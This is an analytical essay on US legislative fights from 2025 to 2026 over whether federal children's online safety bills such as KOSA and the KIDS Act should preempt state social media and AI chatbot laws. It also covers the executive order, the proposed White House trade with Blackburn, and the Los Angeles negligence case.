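Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued at the hearing that any law on social media strikes a balance between permissiveness and protection. He saw no sense in letting each state choose a different balance once Congress has chosen one, because small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford to follow many sets of rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, said that a federal law must be "strong and preemptive" so that all American children have the same high level of protection.

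Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended the clause in different terms, saying she wanted states to be nimble but "we also don't want them to go below a standard ..." That is an argument for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Senate's clause would have set one, whereas section 10 would have taken away the flexibility she wanted states to have.

Lekas's argument has a similar problem. Section 10 would have given children in every state the same protection on the topics it covered, but some children would have had less than before. Although equal treatment matters to a company that must comply in fifty states, it is hard to see why a parent in Texas should give up control over a 14-year-old's account settings so that a parent in another state is no worse off by comparison.

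In reply to the complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws, NCOSE said that technology companies already adjust their services to a user's location, for advertising and for state rules on gambling and pornography (NCOSE's *House Guts KOSA of Key Protections & Adds Preemption Clause*). This is a good answer to Meta, but it does little to answer Obernolte's better point about small companies, which face the same difficulty here as with state chatbot laws.

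Business groups' cost figures don't establish how large this burden is. In its *KOSA Markup Letter* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, cited an estimate that fifty state privacy laws could cost the economy $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate covers privacy laws in general, most of which section 10 would have left in place. The Chamber's main example of a conflict was that a Maryland privacy law may stop companies from collecting the data they need to test AI systems for discrimination under a Colorado law. If it does, the conflict is a real problem, but KOSA wouldn't solve it.

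### First Amendment rulings on state laws

Republicans relied heavily on the argument that preemption takes little protection away from children if courts are going to block the state laws anyway. "A law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child," Bilirakis said. Staff of his committee, House Energy and Commerce, wrote in *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2025) that more than a dozen states had passed broad child safety laws and that courts had temporarily blocked the "vast majority." Their source for the claim about the courts was a June 2024 article, which could not have covered the following 17 months of rulings.

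Later evidence supports them, however. Courts have struck down laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia, and a judge temporarily blocked one in Utah, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026). Many of these laws required companies to check users' ages, and most failed partly because of their exemptions. If a state regulates social networks but exempts news, sports or shopping sites, a judge has to look at what a site publishes to know whether the law applies. Courts treat that as regulating speech by its content, which the First Amendment rarely allows. Sieff, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress*, wrote that mandates on design and duties of care have "consistently failed" in court. They have an interest in saying so because their law firm brought many of the cases, but there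 are many such rulings.

Some state laws remain in force. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's requirement that pornography sites check ages, and 19 states had similar laws by then. A Texas law on age checks in app stores was still in effect in July 2026. In 2024 a federal judge blocked the SCOPE Act's requirement to filter harmful content, but Paxton was still suing TikTok over the act's rule on parental tools more than a year later. Overriding the filtering rule would have made almost no difference to Texas families at that point, but overriding the rule on parental tools would have ended a requirement the state was enforcing.

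Maryland's requirement to assess risks is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Lekas cited a 2024 ruling by a federal appeals court in California, which warned that making platforms assess the risk of harm can turn a rule about design into a rule about content. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Maryland, but judges there might find its reasoning persuasive.

None of this justifies taking away states' power to try again. A state whose law fails in court can rewrite it, and a higher court can lift an injunction, but a state that Congress has preempted can do nothing until Congress changes the law. The First Amendment also limits Congress just as it limits Arkansas. That is a concern for supporters of the Senate's KOSA, which exempts some news and sports sites and imposes the kind of duty of care that Sieff and colleagues expect to fail in court. NCOSE replies that the bill's sponsors have already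 narrowed the duty to a specific list of harms, which helps but doesn't guarantee that it would survive a challenge.

The House bill had the same weakness, despite Bilirakis's confidence in it. It applied only to services that mainly carry users' own content, and the Arkansas court had objected to that distinction because it favored film studios and established media over amateurs. Under section 12, if one part of the act is invalid, the rest stands. If a court had blocked the bill's safeguards, a company could therefore have argued that the override of state laws was still in force. If that argument had succeeded, children would have had neither the federal rules nor the state ones. A state would have answered that its law can't "relate to" provisions that no longer operate, and it is unclear which side would have won.

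### The defense bill and the suspected exchange

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in November that Republican leaders were trying to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the NDAA, StateScoop reported. More than 200 organizations, including Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsSOS and ParentsTogether Action, objected in a letter of November 19, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The signatories said states were acting on harms that included sexualized conversations between chatbots and minors. The committee released its child safety bills six days after the letter.

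Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, made the suspicion public the next day. In *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* (Toscano and Hayden, 2025), they cited a report by Politico Pro, a subscription news service, and wrote that Capitol Hill insiders widely believed Republican leaders were offering the child safety bills so that advocates would "stand down" on AI preemption. On December 1, Sacha Haworth, head of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, accused House Republicans of "dangling" a toothless KOSA to win a permanent ban on state AI laws (Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

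The same party's leaders pursued both measures in the same weeks, but the exchange itself is an inference. Toscano and Hayden passed on another outlet's account of what unnamed people believed, and neither they nor Haworth pointed to an actual offer. Bloomberg Government's *House GOP Kids Online Safety Bill to Face Hurdles With Advocates* (2025) reports, citing five industry and advocacy officials, that House Republicans were already rewriting KOSA by October 21 to deal with constitutional objections. That was weeks before Scalise's remarks, so the bill probably wasn't written as a bargaining chip, although leaders could still have timed its release with the NDAA in mind.

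It would also have been strange to try to win over ParentsSOS with a bill that removed the duty of care. The bills may have been better suited to persuading hesitant members of Congress, who could have voted to block state AI laws and told voters that they had protected children the same month. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the White House negotiated an explicit trade with Blackburn in 2026. This makes the earlier suspicion more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone proposed such a trade in 2025.

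Toscano and Hayden wanted Congress to consider child safety and AI in separate bills, and thought a federal AI standard might justify overriding some state laws. They objected to deciding both issues under the pressure of a must-pass defense bill, whose wording lobbyists could change with little public scrutiny.

Leaders may have hoped that the groups would stand down, but the groups did not. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for AI preemption, though leaders were "still looking at other places" (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). Congress passed the NDAA without AI preemption.

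### The executive order

Within hours, the groups heard that President Trump might act against state AI laws by executive order. On December 5, Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsSOS, NCOSE and 18 other organizations wrote to him that they had only just learned of the Republican leaders' retreat when they heard this. Their letter, printed in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), accepted that a patchwork of laws could slow innovation, but asked Trump to seek a federal standard through an ordinary bill that would leave states free to legislate on future threats.

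Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, the day of the subcommittee's vote on KOSA. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also called for the president's advisers to draft a federal law to preempt state AI laws.

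The order barred that draft from proposing to override state laws on child safety. The groups could count this as a limited concession. The exception applied to the advisers' recommendations to Congress, but the order did not similarly limit the task force's lawsuits. The order also did not define a child safety law. California's rules on companion chatbots protect adults as well as children, so a company could argue that the exception did not cover them.

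## The 2026 offer to pass KOSA in exchange for overriding state AI laws

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for AI legislation that included blocking state AI safety laws. By June it was discussing terms with Marsha Blackburn, whose reversal had helped end the moratorium a year earlier. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the White House would support several of Blackburn's bills, and the package would override some state AI laws. Her office listed the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their likeness. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the package would also include the App Store Accountability Act. That bill would make app stores check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an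 app.

### How much state law the package would override

Blackburn's spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety." The statement rules out very little, because it would also be true of a clause that overrode every state law on chatbots and social media but spared state laws on AI in hiring. Such a clause would remove most of what the children's groups had been defending since 2025.

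Mitchell reported that Blackburn made a more specific promise, that preemption would cover only matters related to the child safety bills in the package. This subject-matter preemption would reassure someone worried about hiring laws, but it would reassure a children's group less, because the subject is children's online safety.

Which state laws the exchange would override depends on how Congress defines the subject of the preemption clause. KOSA also regulates parental tools, so Texas would probably lose its rule on them unless the clause exempted stricter state laws. KOSA barely covers standalone chatbots, so California's companion chatbot law should survive if the clause reaches only what KOSA regulates. If the clause covers "children's online safety" in general, California would lose that law and get almost no chatbot protections in return.

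White House staff at least raised the wider version in the second week of June, when they presented five points to advocacy groups, two of them about state AI laws. People familiar with the meeting told Mitchell that these points covered state laws that conflict with KOSA or the app store bill, all state social media protections, and state versions of the GUARD Act, the bill to keep chatbots away from minors. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and that the White House had no position on the proposals. The proposals still went well beyond Trump's executive order of six months earlier, which told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws.

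The three-year term that some outlets give for Blackburn's package seems to come from a different bill. Axios reports it only for a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would preempt state AI laws for three years and require certain developers to address risks before releasing models. Axios gives no end date for Blackburn's clause. A state could revive a suspended law after three years, but under a permanent clause it would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

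### Whom the White House consulted

Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that the advocacy groups at the June meeting were the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, NCOSE, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. He describes all but the last as conservative. The administration met separately with companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. A mother whose child died by suicide told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had left survivor parents out of its conversations.

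NCOSE's attendance doesn't mean that it supported the trade. Three weeks earlier, NCOSE, Fairplay, ParentsTogether Action and dozens of other organizations had urged Trahan to walk away from her talks with Obernolte. In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), they asked her to reject "any deal that would preempt state AI laws" and offered to help write a federal baseline instead. Common Sense did not sign the letter, but it had taken a similar position in March. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), James Steyer said that the federal government could set a floor and that states should remain free to build on it.

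Both documents predate the June offer, and neither mentions KOSA. They show that these groups opposed preemption of state AI laws in general, but not what any of them would have accepted in exchange for a duty of care.

The Institute for Family Studies was more open to a bargain. Its technology scholar, Daniel Cochrane, told Mitchell that preemption must always match the protections in the federal bill, and that his group would oppose the "maximalist" version some White House officials wanted. Other advocates trusted Blackburn but were withholding endorsements until they saw the wording.

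One advocate who had worked on KOSA was alarmed that Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to the package, and suspected that any version of KOSA Meta would accept would be a bad one. The suspicion is reasonable, but Meta had another reason to change its mind. The app store bill could shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google, so Meta might have liked the package even if it included a strong version of KOSA.

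### Reasons to accept the trade, and to refuse it

The best reason to accept the offer was that a Republican president might persuade the House to support the duty of care. The House had let the Senate's KOSA die in 2024 and had since dropped the duty of care from its own version. Survivor parents had tried for years to change the House's position, without success. In June, Blackburn said the White House had "signaled its support for the duty of care," Axios reported.

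The trade might also do little harm if the clause were narrow. Thayer (2026), in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, calls preemption a bargain in which Congress may take more from the states only if it gives families more in return. He thinks Congress would have to pass KOSA, the app store bill, age checks for pornography sites and a right for families to sue chatbot companies in order to displace the states entirely. He prefers conflict preemption, which displaces only state laws that interfere with the federal one, and he believed Blackburn and the White House were moving toward that approach.

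But Thayer also says that conflict preemption would give companies much more uniformity than a federal floor, and it's hard to see how it could do this while families lose so little. Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. A company can usually satisfy two safety rules by obeying the stricter one, so most of the extra uniformity would have to come from the second kind of conflict.

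If Congress makes app stores check ages and a state makes each social media app check them too, an app can comply with both. But the company's lawyers would argue that Congress wanted a single check so that families wouldn't have to prove their ages repeatedly. If a court agrees, the state loses a law that parents had thought was safe. Otherwise, the company still has to follow different rules in different states and has gained very little from the deal. The children's groups would therefore give up little under the clause only to the extent that it failed to give the companies what they wanted.

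Some supporters of AI preemption also criticized the deal. R Street, which had backed the Blackburn-Cruz compromise in 2025, expected "Swiss cheese" preemption that let existing state rules stand while Congress added new federal ones. It considered KOSA the most damaging bill in the package, on free speech grounds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, still regards the removal of the 2025 moratorium as a mistake. It wanted Congress to pass AI preemption on its own and keep working on the children's bills. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, Loesel (2026) described the deal as trading free expression online for free markets.

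These critics weaken the political case for the trade. Blackburn needed supporters of AI preemption to accept KOSA in return, but some of the most committed supporters were unwilling to do so.

R Street's prediction of long court battles should also worry the children's groups. As with the November House bill, a court could strike down the federal protections but leave the override of state AI laws in force, because the override doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Congress could prevent this by specifying that the override lapses if a court blocks the duty, and it would be sensible for the groups to demand that.

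Parents would also give up laws that their state attorney general can enforce, in exchange for a duty of care that only the FTC could enforce under the 2025 Senate text. The terms that White House staff presented in June put both state social media laws and state chatbot laws at risk, so the groups had good reason not to agree. A clause that overrode only state laws that actually conflict with federal law, with an exception for stricter state laws, would have been a much better offer.

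### The KIDS Act's clause on state laws

Meanwhile, the House was moving toward that kind of clause in its own bill. The KIDS Act, which contains the House version of KOSA, had cleared committee in March on a party-line vote. In May, 44 attorneys general from both parties opposed it, arguing that it would broadly preempt state laws, including laws on chatbots, and replace them with ineffective federal standards (California Attorney General's *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe* (2026)). They wrote that many of them supported the Senate's KOSA, partly because it preserved the states' authority (Hawaii Attorney General 2026).

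On June 22 the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, announced a rewritten version. The November 2025 bill would have overridden any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Section 704 of the new text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), overrides a state law only where it "conflicts with a provision of this Act." It exempts state contract, tort and product liability law, as well as any state law that gives minors greater protection.

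This reverses the result for Texas parents, because their state's rule on parental tools should survive wherever it gives children more protection than the federal one. State chatbot laws should survive too, and states could require more than the KIDS Act does. The act requires chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human, give them crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours, according to Bernard (2026) in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The bill also contains no general override of state AI laws, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

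Pallone, who had warned in December that the earlier clause could shut bereaved parents out of court, now called the bill "a floor, not a ceiling." The Center for Democracy & Technology, whose witness had opposed the November override, called the new clause "appropriately narrow," according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). The center still thought the bill's incentives for age verification raised serious constitutional problems.

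The rewrite covered users that companies "should have known" were minors, which made it easier to hold companies to the rules. But it did not restore the duty of care or lengthen the list of harms. Gus Bilirakis told the House that KOSA dealt with eating disorders and self-harm content, though neither is on the bill's list of harms that platforms must address. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician who spoke for the bill, said she was still seeking a duty of care that covered eating disorders, anxiety and suicidality.

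The groups reacted differently. Fairplay (2026) welcomed the House vote as a step toward a KOSA with a duty of care, though "not enough," and thanked ParentsSOS for working to strengthen the bill in its final week. Maurine Molak, who had complained in November that House members barely spoke to the parents, watched the debate from the gallery as Guthrie credited her and Deb Schmill, another bereaved mother, with helping to shape the legislation. NCOSE had urged the House to reject the bill in *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026), published before the rewrite. But on the day of the vote it also hosted a briefing at which a law professor said the bill would shield companies from lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

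Parents had a difficult choice at the end of June. The House bill protected stricter state laws but had no duty of care. Blackburn's package would include the duty but override some state laws. The Senate's KOSA on its own would include the duty and protect stricter state laws, but nobody had shown that it could pass the House.

### The Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube

Shortly before the House vote, Maria Cantwell told reporters that the KIDS Act's preemption language would have prevented landmark social media cases in California if it had been law (Axios). She and Richard Blumenthal argued that such cases were the only ones so far to hold platforms accountable (IAPP's *US House passes the KIDS Act*).

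The 2026 Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube is a good test of this claim because it was a negligence suit over the design of their platforms. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Under Section 213 of the KIDS Act, platforms must have reasonable policies on certain harms, but nothing in this requirement may be read to "impose a duty of care."

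In *OPPOSE H.R. 7757* (2026), the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, described how a company might use that line. It argued that if federal law specifies that platforms owe no duty, a state negligence claim conflicts with federal law, leaving the exception for tort law with nothing to preserve. The group's members bring such suits, so they have a financial interest, but they also know what defendants tend to argue.

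They were writing about the March text, but the argument is weak when applied to the text that passed. Section 213 provides only that one part of the federal act doesn't create a duty, and the duty in the Los Angeles case came from California law. Even if a court saw a conflict, the exceptions in section 704 apply "notwithstanding" the rule on conflicts, so the exception for tort law should take precedence. Pallone also told the House that the clause was meant to let current lawsuits continue, including those based on a duty of care, and a judge in doubt could take that into account.

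The best precedent for Cantwell's side is probably *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The Supreme Court blocked a negligence suit over a car without an airbag because the suit would have frustrated the government's plan to let car makers choose among several safety devices. It did so even though the federal statute said that meeting a safety standard didn't exempt a company from common law liability. Meta could argue that Congress likewise chose to let platforms write their own policies. But the statute in *Geier* did not say, as section 704 does, that nothing in it preempts state tort law.

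The Los Angeles case would most likely have gone ahead, so Cantwell overstated the danger when she said the clause would have prevented it. The bill could still have helped Meta and YouTube defend themselves. Courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof, so the companies could have told the jury that they had every policy and default setting Congress asked for. A weak federal standard can make a case harder to win even if it preempts nothing, which is a good reason to restore the duty of care to the bill.

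### The committee vote and the defense bill

The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29 under a fast-track procedure that requires support from two-thirds of those voting. The bill received 11 more votes than it needed. Blumenthal had already declared it dead in the Senate.

On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA, which included the duty of care, while parents in the room held up pictures of their dead children. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the committee's leaders wanted a clean bill, and that Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew an amendment on mental health advertising for that reason. Josh Golin's remark that day about both chambers respecting state laws suggests that the bill did not include Blackburn's trade.

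The committee also approved the CHATBOT Act. Ted Cruz said it would require AI companies to direct suicidal minors to crisis services and to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's. In 2025, the groups objected that Congress had nothing to replace state chatbot laws. They could no longer make that objection if the bill passes, but they could still ask why a federal rule should stop a state from going further.

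Cruz planned to seek a vote in the full Senate and negotiate with the House. Rand Paul then blocked Blumenthal's attempt to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and by early December Congress had enacted neither KOSA nor an override of state AI laws.

That left the fiscal 2027 defense bill as a possible vehicle. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate's package of proposed changes contained a different child safety measure, by Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp's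 November 17 report mentions neither KOSA nor AI preemption, but this is only weak evidence that both were out of the bill, since negotiators can add provisions until Congress's final votes.
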